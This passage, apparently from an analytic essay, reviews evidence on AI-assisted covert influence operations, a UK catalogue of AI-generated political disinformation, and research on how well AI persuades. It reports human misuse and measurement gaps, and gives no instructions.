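Covert influence operations show the same gap between activity and effect. OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models, from 2024, described five operations. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Models were weaker then and mostly wrote posts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports that covert operations now hold two-way conversations with members of the public, the format in which AI persuades best. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect of those conversations.

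*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) catalogues 112 cases, of which 71 had political themes. More than half of the 112 misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or believed, most often with fake video or audio. The catalogue shows that people make this material and what it contains, but the material's effect on political attitudes is, as the analysis acknowledges, the most fiercely argued part of the debate about misinformation.

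These cases test only part of what an agent might eventually do. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, a writer for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion much more widely, to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what people think others believe. Linch judges that AI probably does not yet beat professionals outside the laboratory, but also that its persuasive ability is measured much less well than its skill in mathematics or cybersecurity. This wider set of skills includes getting a stranger to reply, which AI still seems to be bad at, judging by the campaign figures. If agents became good at it, their influence could rise sharply even if each conversation were no more persuasive.
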